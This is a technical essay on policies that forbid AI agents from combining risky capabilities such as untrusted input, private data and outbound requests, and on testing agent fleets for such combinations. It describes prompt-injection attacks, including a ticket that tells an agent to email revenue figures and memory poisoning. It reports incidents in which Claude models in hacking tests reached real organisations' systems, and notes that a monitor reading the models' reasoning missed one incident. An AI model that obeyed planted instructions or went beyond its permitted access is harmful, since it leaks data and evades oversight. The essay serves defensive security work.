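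Software can check a list of exclusions quickly, but Li and colleagues show that checking the underlying policy directly is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result, under mild assumptions, for checking whether any series of permitted changes in a modern access-control model could give someone access they shouldn't have. Their algorithm is much faster than trying every possibility, but realistic examples with mutually exclusive attributes pushed it close to its worst case. A company with many agents would do better to check its configuration after every change than to try to prove that no future change could break the rule.

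Separation of duty also relies on two people being unlikely to conspire. Two agents that run on the same model may be misled by the same text, and one can pass it to the other in an ordinary message. Splitting a job between agents therefore protects less than splitting it between employees, unless something limits what the agents can send each other.

A rule can also depend on what someone has already seen. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalized a practice from financial firms, where an analyst who has inside information about one oil company must not advise its competitor. The model puts competing companies in the same conflict class and lets each analyst open the files of at most one company per class. A new analyst may open the files of either Oil Company A or Oil Company B. After opening A's files, the analyst can't open B's but can still open a bank's.

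Software that enforces this rule has to record which files each person has opened. Brewer and Nash give the example of a manager who wants one analyst to cover for a sick colleague. The manager can't tell from a list of permissions whether this is safe, because the answer depends on which files the analyst has already read. The record also has to cover every program the analyst uses, or the analyst could open a competitor's files by switching software. For an agent, the record has to carry over to any subagent it starts and any later session it leaves notes for.

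### One agent, three checks

The shop can check its support agent when an engineer designs it, when software launches it, or each time it touches data. Suppose the agent has these tools, and the database password is in a file it can read, so it also has secrets:

| Tool | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Read a ticket | Untrusted content |
| Look up an order | Production data |
| Change an order | Production data, write access |
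| Open a web page | Untrusted content, external requests |
| Email a customer | External requests |

At the design stage, the engineer adds up the agent's capabilities and finds five of the six, all except CI. The agent breaks the bans on combining untrusted content with write access and secrets with external requests, and it also contains the fourth prohibited set. The engineer moves the password to a broker, turns order changes into proposals for an employee to approve, and replaces the browser with a parcel lookup. The agent still combines untrusted content, production data and external requests, which the three pairings don't cover.

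pitboss' *The Rule of Two*, part of the documentation for a program that coordinates groups of agents, shows how to do this in a configuration file. One agent there reads outsiders' text and internal files but can't change anything. An operator reviews its plan, and a different agent, which never sees the outsiders' text, carries it out. A check at this stage is cheap and prompts people to redesign the agent, but it depends on their getting the categories right. pitboss lists file editing and shell commands as state-changing tools but leaves out the web-fetching tool. An engineer who relied on that list alone could give an agent private files and web access and count only two properties, although the agent could send the files out in a web address. pitboss does warn about this danger further down the same page.

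**At launch.** Designs change after approval. An engineer might restore the browser to deal with a courier that has no tracking service, and nobody would review the design again. Bernstein's *Tool capability matrix and the lethal-trifecta check* describes a check that would catch this. Before starting a coding agent, Bernstein combines the labels of the agent's tools and stops the launch if they include all three of private data, untrusted input and external communication.

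The same check would refuse the redesigned support agent, because it tests what the agent could do, not what a particular ticket requires. The problem is worse for coding agents. According to Bernstein's *Lethal-trifecta security model*, 16 of the 19 coding agents it supports have all three labels by default, so an operator has to restrict those agents' tools before the strict setting is much use. Operators can also log violations without blocking them, or turn enforcement off.

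Bernstein checks only for the trifecta. It doesn't label the tool for deleting files, so an agent that read strangers' bug reports and could delete files would pass. The shop would need to add a write label and the three pairings.

*Innocent until combined* (Sinha, Pamulapati and Khawaja) describes Omnigent, an open-source system from the data company Databricks that was still in alpha when the paper was written. Omnigent lets an agent have all three trifecta capabilities and records which ones it uses during a session. Reading a ticket marks the session as exposed to untrusted content, and reading an internal document marks it as exposed to private data. The marks last until the session ends, and once a session has both, Omnigent blocks anything that would send data out.

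In their demonstration, a customer's ticket contains a note, disguised as a standard procedure for renewals, that tells the agent to email the company's quarterly revenue to an outside address. Without the policy, the agent sends the figures. With it, the agent reads the ticket and the revenue document, but Omnigent blocks the email. Sinha and colleagues say that ordinary work goes through, and they show the agent answering a request for a password-reset link. That request needs no private data, however, and many of the shop's tickets do:

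| Ticket | What the agent reads | Launch check | Session check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you deliver to Norway?" | The ticket | Agent can't start | Reply goes out |
| "Where is my parcel?" | The ticket and the customer's order | Agent can't start | Blocks the reply |
| Hidden instructions to email out other people's orders | The ticket and other people's orders | Agent can't start | Blocks the reply |

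The session check handles the last two tickets identically because it records only the kinds of data the agent has accessed. To let the legitimate reply through, the shop could ask an employee to approve it, or use information-flow labels to confirm that the customer is entitled to see the order. The shop should also start a new session for each ticket, because otherwise one question about a parcel would block every later reply.

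The shop needs checks at more than one point. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a joint guide from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the US agencies CISA and NSA, and three others, warns against checking permissions only at start-up. In one of its scenarios, an attacker compromises a component of a support agent. The agent keeps relying on its permissions from start-up, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. A session check avoids this, but only for actions that pass through the software that does the checking. The launch check should therefore confirm that every tool has a label and goes through that software.

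### Tools that are hard to label

An inbox contains private data, and anyone can write to it. Reading one message can therefore give an agent two of the trifecta's three properties, with only the ability to send missing. The inbox may also contain password-reset links, which an attacker could use like credentials. It is safest to label an inbox tool as untrusted content, private data and secrets. An engineer can offer a narrower tool with fewer labels, such as one that returns only meeting dates. The shop's order database has a milder form of the same problem, because customers write their own delivery notes.

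A shell is worse because, according to pitboss, it is the broadest capability and covers most of the others. Bernstein labels it with private data and external communication but not with untrusted input, although a shell with network access can download a stranger's web page just as a browser can. Under those labels, an agent with only a shell would pass the trifecta check.

A shell can't have one fixed label, because what it can do depends on where it runs. On an engineer's laptop, it can probably read passwords, change files and contact any server. In a sandbox with no network, no credentials and a disposable copy of public code, it may only expose the agent to untrusted content. The policy should therefore label each combination of shell and sandbox, and label an unrestricted shell with every capability that the machine and its network allow.

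The effect of other tools depends on how the agent uses them. A comment on a public issue is an external request, but a comment on a private one may stay inside the company. Bernstein labels whole tools, so it can't distinguish the two. Omnigent can inspect the details of a call and treat an external web address differently from an internal one. The alternative is to split a tool in two and give the agent only the half it needs.

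Bernstein treats a tool with no label as having all three capabilities, so an agent with even one such tool can't start under the strict setting. This protects secrets better than the Microsoft framework's default, which treats unlabelled output as public. But it also pressures people to label new tools quickly, and a careless label may be more dangerous than a missing one because nobody will look at it again. Bernstein also lets a file in the project's working directory override its built-in labels. An agent that can edit that file could weaken the check for its next launch, so the operator should keep the labels where no agent can change them.

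A tool's own description is poor evidence for its label. Ravindran and Deochake tested 16 tools, eight of them malicious copies with unchanged descriptions. Using descriptions alone, their logic program rejected five of the eight malicious tools and five of the eight honest ones. When they added records of what the tools did in trial runs, it rejected six malicious tools and no honest ones, though it restricted all eight honest ones. When they also analysed the source code, it rejected seven malicious tools and two honest ones, including an administration tool with legitimate uses for running code and capturing the screen. The sample is small, but it suggests that better evidence of what a tool can do doesn't settle whether the tool should be allowed to do it.

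### Agents that break the rule together

Two agents can each obey the policy and still violate it together, as can two sessions when one leaves notes for the other. Suppose the shop has one agent that reads tickets and saves notes about common complaints in a shared folder. Each week, a second agent reads the folder and the order database, then emails a report to suppliers. The first agent reads untrusted content but can write only to that folder, which the shop has treated as harmless. The second has access to production data and can make external requests, and its designer regards the notes as internal. An attacker could write a ticket asking for customers' addresses to be included in the supplier report, and the first agent might copy that request into its notes.

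No check that looks at one agent at a time can deal with this reliably. A second shop could have the same two agents, with the same tools and labels, but no shared folder. The check would have to give both shops the same result, even though only the first has a route from a stranger's ticket to an outgoing email. To tell the shops apart, the software needs information about how the agents are connected.

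Brewer and Nash found the same gap. Under the rule, one analyst may read the files of Oil Company A and a bank, and another may read those of Oil Company B and the same bank. But if the first analyst copies A's information into the bank's files, the second can read it alongside B's. Brewer and Nash therefore barred analysts from writing to one company's files if they can read undisguised information about another. An analyst who has opened both A's files and the bank's can then write to neither. *On the Chinese Wall Model* (Kessler, 1992) calls this very restrictive and proposes letting the list of conflicts grow as information moves.

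The shop can do something similar by drawing a map. Each agent, folder, memory and cache is a point on it, and an arrow goes from one point to another wherever text or data can pass. A subagent usually has arrows in both directions, because it receives instructions and returns results. The software then calculates an effective set of capabilities for each agent a:

E(a) = C(a) ∪ S(b), for every b with a path to a

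C(a) is the agent's own set. S(b) is the part of b's set that can travel along the arrows: untrusted content, private or production data, secrets, and the fact that b runs in CI. CI is included because an agent in a build pipeline may be able to start a job that has production data. Write access and external requests don't travel, since receiving a note doesn't give an agent a new tool. The forbidden sets then apply to E(a) instead of C(a). This check covers whole agents and needs only the map, while information-flow control does the same for individual pieces of data.

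In the first shop, untrusted content passes from the note-taker through the folder to the reporting agent. The reporting agent's effective set becomes untrusted content, production data and external requests, so the software blocks the agent from launching.

Checking each agent separately can miss forbidden combinations that arise when agents are connected. In an extreme case, one agent has untrusted content, CI and secrets, and another has write access, production data and external requests. Neither agent has all the capabilities in any of the four forbidden sets, but a single arrow from the first to the second gives the second an effective set of all six capabilities.

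Omnigent takes a simpler approach that doesn't need a map. Sinha and colleagues advise treating a subagent's instructions as untrusted, since they come from another agent, not a trusted person. A subagent that then reads private data can't send anything out. This is a sensible default, but the mark for private data also has to pass to the subagent with the instructions. Otherwise a parent agent could read the revenue figures, include them in its instructions and have the subagent send them.

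The map may show that nearly everything in a company is connected, which is a serious drawback. If every agent reads the same wiki and one of them copies strangers' text into it, all of them receive untrusted content. The shop would then have to break some connections. It could keep separate folders for trusted and untrusted notes, pass a short form with fixed choices instead of free text, or have an employee read the notes before the reporting agent does. Each measure justifies treating one arrow on the map as free of untrusted content, and someone should record the reason.

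### What official guidance asks for

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend many of the parts that a rule against capability combinations needs, though they don't forbid combinations as such. Their guide recommends separating duties between agents, with roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", and controlling what one agent hands to another. It also recommends an approved list of tools and versions, delegations that expire, and a ban on agents changing their own privileges. People should approve high-impact actions, including network traffic leaving the organisation and the deletion of critical records.

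An organisation could follow all this and still run an agent with the whole trifecta, if the agent needed each permission for its job. The guide's broadest restriction says organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, regardless of which capabilities the agents combine. Taken literally, that would rule out the shop's support agent if it could look up orders.

The guide is advice. It presents recommended best practices and describes its contents as general. Kovalsky goes further in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, saying that knowing what an agent can reach is now a "named federal security requirement". He works for Netskope, which sells security software, and his article promotes continuous monitoring of agents. He does identify a real obstacle, which is that an agency can't draw the map if it can't see the connections through which its agents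 act. In a Netskope-sponsored survey of 275 federal security and technology leaders, only 24% reported high or complete visibility into those connections.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, promotes "least agency". As Kovalsky describes it, an agent should have a fixed set of tools and data sources instead of broad access. This makes a rule easier to enforce, because software can check a fixed set before the agent launches. But a fixed set can still contain a forbidden combination, so the rule is still needed.

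The Frontier Model Forum comes closest to a ban, but its brief calls a prohibition on the full trifecta only "one proposed mitigation" and leaves the decision to each deployer. The brief doesn't mention separate bans on the three pairings, so a company that wants to prohibit them has to write its own policy.

### A sample policy

The following policy would work for the shop. It is in pseudocode, so an engineer would have to translate it for a particular system.

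```
POLICY  agent capabilities
OWNER   J. Hall, head of security

FORBID  untrusted + write
FORBID  ci + production
FORBID  secrets + external
FORBID  untrusted + private + external
NOTE    production data always counts as private

LABELS of a tool:
    if the register lists this exact version, use its labels
    otherwise, use every label

EFFECTIVE SET of an agent:
    start with the labels of the place where it runs
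    add the labels of every tool it can call
    for each agent or store with a path to it:
        add any untrusted, ci, production, private
        or secrets labels found there

CHECK before launch, and after any change to a tool,
a label, a connection or an exception:
    if the register doesn't list the agent: DENY
    for each forbidden set inside the effective set:
        if no current exception covers it: DENY
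            and report the tools and the path
    if the check can't finish: DENY
    otherwise: ALLOW

EXCEPTION
    agent       support replies
    covers      untrusted + private + external
    condition   once a session has read private data,
                an employee approves each message
    approved    J. Hall, 7 October 2026
    expires     31 December 2026

No agent may edit this policy, the register or the map.
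```

The redesigned support agent can read untrusted content, access production data and make external requests. This combination matches the last forbidden set, so the agent can run only because of the exception. It can answer the question about Norway by itself, but after it looks up an order, an employee must approve its reply. The agent stops on 1 January unless someone renews the exception, so Hall has to ask whether the approvals are working and whether a narrower tool could replace them.

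The supplier report has no exception, so the policy blocks it and lists the path through the shared folder. Hall doesn't have to grant an exception for the report to run. If the note-taker filled in a form with fixed complaint categories, an engineer could remove the untrusted label from that connection, and the policy would allow the report.

Much of the judgment in this policy goes into assigning labels. An order change that only creates a proposal doesn't need the write label, and a broker's parcel lookup doesn't need the secrets label. An engineer under pressure could relabel a dangerous tool as harmless. Hall should therefore approve label changes as well as exceptions, with a written reason for each label removed.

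## How to test the rule across many deployments

Under the shop's policy, whether an agent may run depends on a register of tools and a map of connections, either of which may be wrong. Hall, who owns the policy, needs to know whether each deployment has a forbidden combination of capabilities and whether harm follows if an attacker hijacks the model.

A program can check a declared configuration for every forbidden combination. Ten agents and four forbidden sets need only 40 comparisons, and ten agents can have at most 90 direct one-way links between them, so checking every agent and every path takes a moment. Hall can't check for harm as completely, because an attacker can word an instruction in endless ways. She can only try some attacks and estimate the rest. She should therefore report whether the configuration complies separately from whether any attack succeeded, since the second result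 covers only the attacks that somebody tried.

Four tests cover both questions: an inventory, harmless probes, planted instructions and a retest after every change.

### The inventory

For each agent, an engineer does the following:

1. List every tool and every operation it offers. A connector that can both read issues and delete repositories needs two entries.
2. List every credential that the agent or its tools can use, and look up its permissions with the service that issued it. A token's name is a poor guide to what it allows.
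3. List every network route out of the place where the agent runs, including proxies and approved domains.
4. List every folder, queue, memory and other agent that it exchanges text with.
5. Run the policy on the result.

OpenAI advises companies to record each capability's expected effect and which deployments may use it. Testers can later compare their results with this record.

The fleet passes if the register includes every running agent, every tool has a label, and no effective set contains a forbidden combination without a current exception. To find unregistered agents, Hall needs a list that their owners didn't write, such as the model provider's bill or a network log of the machines that call a model.

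An inventory covers only declared capabilities, so it can miss ones the agent actually has. If the documentation describes a firewall rule that nobody switched on, the inventory will still list the agent as offline.

### Harmless probes

To measure actual capability, an engineer runs a script in the agent's own environment, with the same credentials and network rules. The script attempts a harmless version of every capability, including those the register says the agent lacks. For example, it could:

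- open a dummy file in the folder where the machine keeps its credentials
- create an empty file and delete it
- request one invented customer's record from the live database
- send a random number to a server that the shop owns outside its own network

If the number appears in the server's log, the engineer knows this agent sent it. The engineer should repeat the probes through the agent's own tools, because a tool may run in a less restricted environment than the shell, as Claude Code's file reader did.

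The agent passes if every capability the probes reveal is on its register of declared capabilities. An undeclared capability is a failure even if it doesn't complete a forbidden combination, because the register is incomplete. Hall then adds the capability to the register and runs the policy again.

A probe can prove that a capability exists but not that it doesn't, so a failed probe is never enough reason to remove a label. For example, a network that blocks web requests may still allow DNS lookups, which translate site names into addresses and can carry data in the name.

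### Ten agents on paper and in fact

Suppose the shop now has ten agents. "Private" in the table means private data other than live records.

| Agent | Declared capabilities | Inventory | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support replies | Untrusted, production, external | Allowed by exception | As declared |
| Code reviewer | Untrusted, CI, external | Pass | As declared |
| Test runner | CI | Passes alone, fails with stock forecaster | As declared |
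| Stock forecaster | Production | Passes alone, fails with test runner | As declared |
| Invoice reader | Untrusted, private | Pass | **Fail:** also has external |
| Ticket sorter | Untrusted, write | **Fail** | As declared |
| Release publisher | CI, secrets, external | **Fail** | As declared |
| Price watcher | Untrusted, external | Pass | As declared |
| Status poster | Write, external | Pass | As declared |
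| Handbook helper | Private | Pass | As declared |

The ticket sorter reads customers' messages and can close their tickets, so it breaks the ban on combining untrusted content with write access. The release publisher can read the key it uses to publish the shop's software. Staged writes would fix the ticket sorter, and a credential broker would fix the release publisher.

The test runner and the stock forecaster each obey the policy. But whenever someone changes the forecasting code, the test runner adds a trial forecast to the forecaster's queue, and the forecaster runs it on live orders. A code change can therefore start a job that reads production data. The ban on CI agents with access to production data is meant to prevent this. Hall finds the problem only because the inventory includes the queue. If the trial forecasts used invented orders in a separate environment, the two agents could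 stay connected.

The invoice reader compares suppliers' invoices with the shop's purchase orders and drafts entries for a bookkeeper. It is registered as running in a sandbox with no network access, but the probe's random number reaches the outside server because an engineer opened the network months ago to install a package and never closed it. An invoice containing malicious instructions could therefore make the agent send the shop's purchase prices to an attacker.

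If Hall checked each agent's declared capabilities separately, seven of the ten would pass. The map reduces that to five, and the probes reduce it to four.

### A sealed environment that was open

Something similar happened at Anthropic, which has far more security staff than the shop. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models were taking hacking tests, in which they had to break into invented targets and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told them in its prompts that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that ran the test environment, and neither company knew.

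The incidents show how long a false declaration can go unnoticed. The earliest incident in the July disclosure dates from April, and Anthropic found it only when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after a similar disclosure by OpenAI. Anthropic says that carefully checking every route to the internet before testing began would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. A single probe to an outside server might have been enough to reveal it. The incidents don't show how ordinary agents behave, because Anthropic had told these models to attack something and ran them without the safeguards that its released models have.

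Even the review depended partly on a declaration, because it covered runs in which Anthropic believed the models could have reached the internet. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported that it had missed a set of runs that also had internet access, including a fourth incident from January. It then scanned a much larger set of about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. The company now asks outside evaluators to verify that configuration before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for flaws in its sandbox and then try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. A model may find escape routes that an engineer's script doesn't cover, although its failure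 to escape doesn't prove that the sandbox is secure.

Anthropic also wants prompts to use the wording "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open, which would make the claim false.

### A planted instruction and a dummy secret

After the probes, Hall can test what happens when an attacker gets an instruction in front of the model. The order matters, because a test attack in an environment that is secretly open could harm outsiders. For the support agent, the test goes like this:

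1. An engineer copies the agent into a test environment and replaces its customer records with invented ones. One record contains a dummy password that opens nothing but triggers an alert if anyone tries it.
2. The engineer writes a ticket with an ordinary question about a parcel and a hidden instruction to email the password to an outside address, which the shop secretly controls.
3. The agent handles the ticket as usual. The employee who approves its replies takes part without knowing which tickets are tests, because the agent's exception depends on that approval.
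4. The engineer looks for effects outside the agent, in the receiving mailbox, the server logs and the order database.

The agent passes if no forbidden effect was completed, whatever text the model produced. For example, it passes if the employee stopped the email containing the password, even if the model's output says the email was sent. It fails if the model's reply is a refusal but loads an image whose address contains the password. AgentDojo scores its attacks the same way.

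A model's own account of its behavior can be misleading. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents largely to the models' belief that they were in a simulation, because the models had written this in their reasoning. It later concluded that this reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. A monitor that read the models' reasoning would also have missed one of the incidents, because it judged from that reasoning that nothing real was at risk.

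Hall should still record attempts. OpenAI describes a coding agent that, while fixing a bug, reads text in the repository telling it to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. The agent may propose both changes, but the repository's rules keep them out of production. OpenAI treats the attempt and the completed effect as separate facts and wants the record to link each attempt to the policy decision and the result. If attempts rise while completed effects stay at zero, the shop is relying more on its outer controls.

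A strong model may ignore every planted instruction, in which case the test doesn't exercise the controls behind the model. Hall should therefore run the test again with a script that replaces the model and makes the forbidden calls directly, as a fully hijacked model would. If the script's email reaches the outside mailbox, the deployment fails, however well the real model behaved. This run comes closest to showing whether a hijack would lead to harm, but it is still a sample, because the script tries only the calls and disguises that an engineer thought of.

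Thirty independent runs without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of about 10%, and ruling out lower rates takes more runs. The engineer should treat any unexpected message to the outside address as a leak, since the model may have encoded the password in it.

Delayed attacks are harder to test for. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) classified 116 papers by how quickly the attacks they studied take effect. None of the benchmarks in the survey measured attacks that build up over several sessions, although one of the attacks planted false entries in agents' memory through ordinary queries and succeeded 98.2% of the time. Chu classified the papers alone. The survey also mostly left out industry reports, so it may have missed companies' private tests.

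The shop can partly make up for this by scoring the test later. If an agent keeps notes, Hall should leave the planted text in place, start fresh sessions, and run every nightly or weekly job that reads those notes before recording a pass.

### A retest after every change

A pass applies only to the configuration the engineer tested, so software should save a fingerprint of each agent's tool definitions, credential permissions, network rules, workflow files and model version, and compare it with the live configuration. When something changes, the software should rerun the inventory for the whole fleet, which uses almost no resources. It should rerun the probes and planted-instruction tests only for the changed agent and every agent that receives text from it.

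Some changes come from outside the company. Suppose the supplier of the shop's status page adds a comment section, and an update to its connector lets the status poster read visitors' comments. The agent can now read untrusted content and also has write access, although nobody at the shop changed it. OpenAI warns that a connector may gain new actions this way and advises companies to keep those actions switched off until the capability's owner has reviewed them.

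Removing access needs a test too. OpenAI points out that stopping a task may leave a token valid if another service already holds it. After Hall revokes a credential, an engineer should try to use it and confirm that the service rejects it. This test would have shown Cline that it had deleted the wrong token.

The retest passes if no new capability goes live before the affected agents have passed again. It can miss a change that doesn't affect the fingerprint, such as when the operator of a remote tool changes the tool's code but not its description. So the shop should also repeat the probes on a schedule, perhaps weekly for agents with exceptions and monthly for the others.

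### How common the combinations are

Security companies often claim that nearly every agent has a dangerous combination. DTEX's *98% of AI Agents Are Living in the Lethal Trifecta* (2026) calls the trifecta the "default state of nearly every AI agent already running inside the enterprise". The 98% figure comes from *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 3 June 2026), which found the trifecta in 98 of 100 agent products. The two exceptions were a general assistant and a data engineering agent.

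The sample consists of well-known products, not agents that companies have configured and deployed. Neelou and colleagues chose them for their market relevance and to represent ten classes of agent. According to Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, a product needed at least two of four traits to qualify: autonomous action, tool use, persistent memory and the ability to break a task into steps. The study excluded products that only chat, which are the most likely to lack part of the trifecta. Because the sample wasn't random, the 98% figure can't be used as an estimate for all agents.

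The definition is also broad. The method counts an agent, whatever its defences, if it reads content from anyone other than its operator, can read private data, and has any default channel for sending data out. An email assistant that needs a person's approval before sending anything would count, even though the Agents Rule of Two would permit it.

Neelou and colleagues describe the third property inconsistently. They call it "outbound action" in their summary, but later refer to the ability to execute tools, which would cover an agent whose only tool does arithmetic. They also say that some calmer classes, such as contained conversational bots, score well because they lack part of the trifecta. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that only two agents in the sample lack any part of it.

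A series of AI programs gathered public documents about each product's default settings, built a profile and calculated the scores. People then reviewed flagged results and approved the final list. The study therefore measures documented capability. Because nobody attacked the agents, it offers no direct evidence for its claim that one hostile document can compromise almost any agent. Neelou and colleagues say that confirmed real-world attacks cluster in the software supply chain, and that researchers have mostly demonstrated the dramatic injection attacks in laboratories.

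The study's publisher, Adversa AI, is a security company that benefits if buyers worry about agents, though it may well be independent of the vendors it rated. Its press release, *AIRQ* (2026), calls the assessment "independent" and lists contributors and reviewers from security bodies such as OWASP. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) likewise credits "independent researchers". Adversa AI's website says that 98% of the agents "ship critically vulnerable out of the box", a stronger claim than a count of capabilities can support.

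The study is still good evidence for the narrower claim that popular agent products usually come with all three capabilities. Bernstein's labels for coding agents also support this claim. A company that runs its first inventory can expect many violations.

Neither source covers the three pairings, because the trifecta doesn't require write access, a build pipeline or a readable credential. The closest evidence for build pipelines is Wang and colleagues' scan of public workflows, but they didn't count the agents that can reach production data.

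A census of MCP tools by capability would help companies label their tools, but it couldn't give the share of agents with a forbidden combination. That depends on which tools each operator connects. Suppose each of the trifecta's three capabilities is present in one tool in five, independently of the others. An agent with k randomly chosen tools would then have all three with probability

(1 − 0.8ᵏ)³

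This comes to about 30% for five tools, 71% for ten and 90% for fifteen. Real operators don't choose tools at random, but the calculation shows how a combination that few individual tools have can still be common among agents.

### What to publish

Better figures would have to come from the companies that run agents. Neelou and colleagues found public evidence for only 17% of the defence credits they awarded, so outsiders can rarely check what vendors say about their controls. Four measures would let companies compare their results without revealing which agents are weak:

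- **Share of agents covered.** This is the number of tested agents divided by the number running. If the model provider's bill showed two agents that the shop had never registered, its coverage would be ten out of twelve. The shop should give separate figures for the inventory, the probes and the planted instructions, because a fleet may have a complete inventory and no probes at all.
- **Violations found.** The shop has four: the ticket sorter, the release publisher, the invoice reader, and the test runner together with the stock forecaster. It should say which test found each one, and how long each took to fix.
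- **Exceptions open.** The shop has one, for support replies. The age of an exception matters as much as the number, since one that Hall renews every quarter has in effect become the policy.
- **Legitimate tasks blocked.** An engineer can replay a sample of ordinary tasks, without any attack, and count those that the agent could complete before the policy but not after it.

A company could improve any one of these figures by making another worse. It could report fewer violations by testing fewer agents or granting more exceptions, and it could eliminate both violations and exceptions by blocking most of its agents' work. If the shop's staff got around such blocks by pasting customers' tickets into a personal chatbot, Hall would probably see a warning sign in only one of the four measures, blocked tasks.
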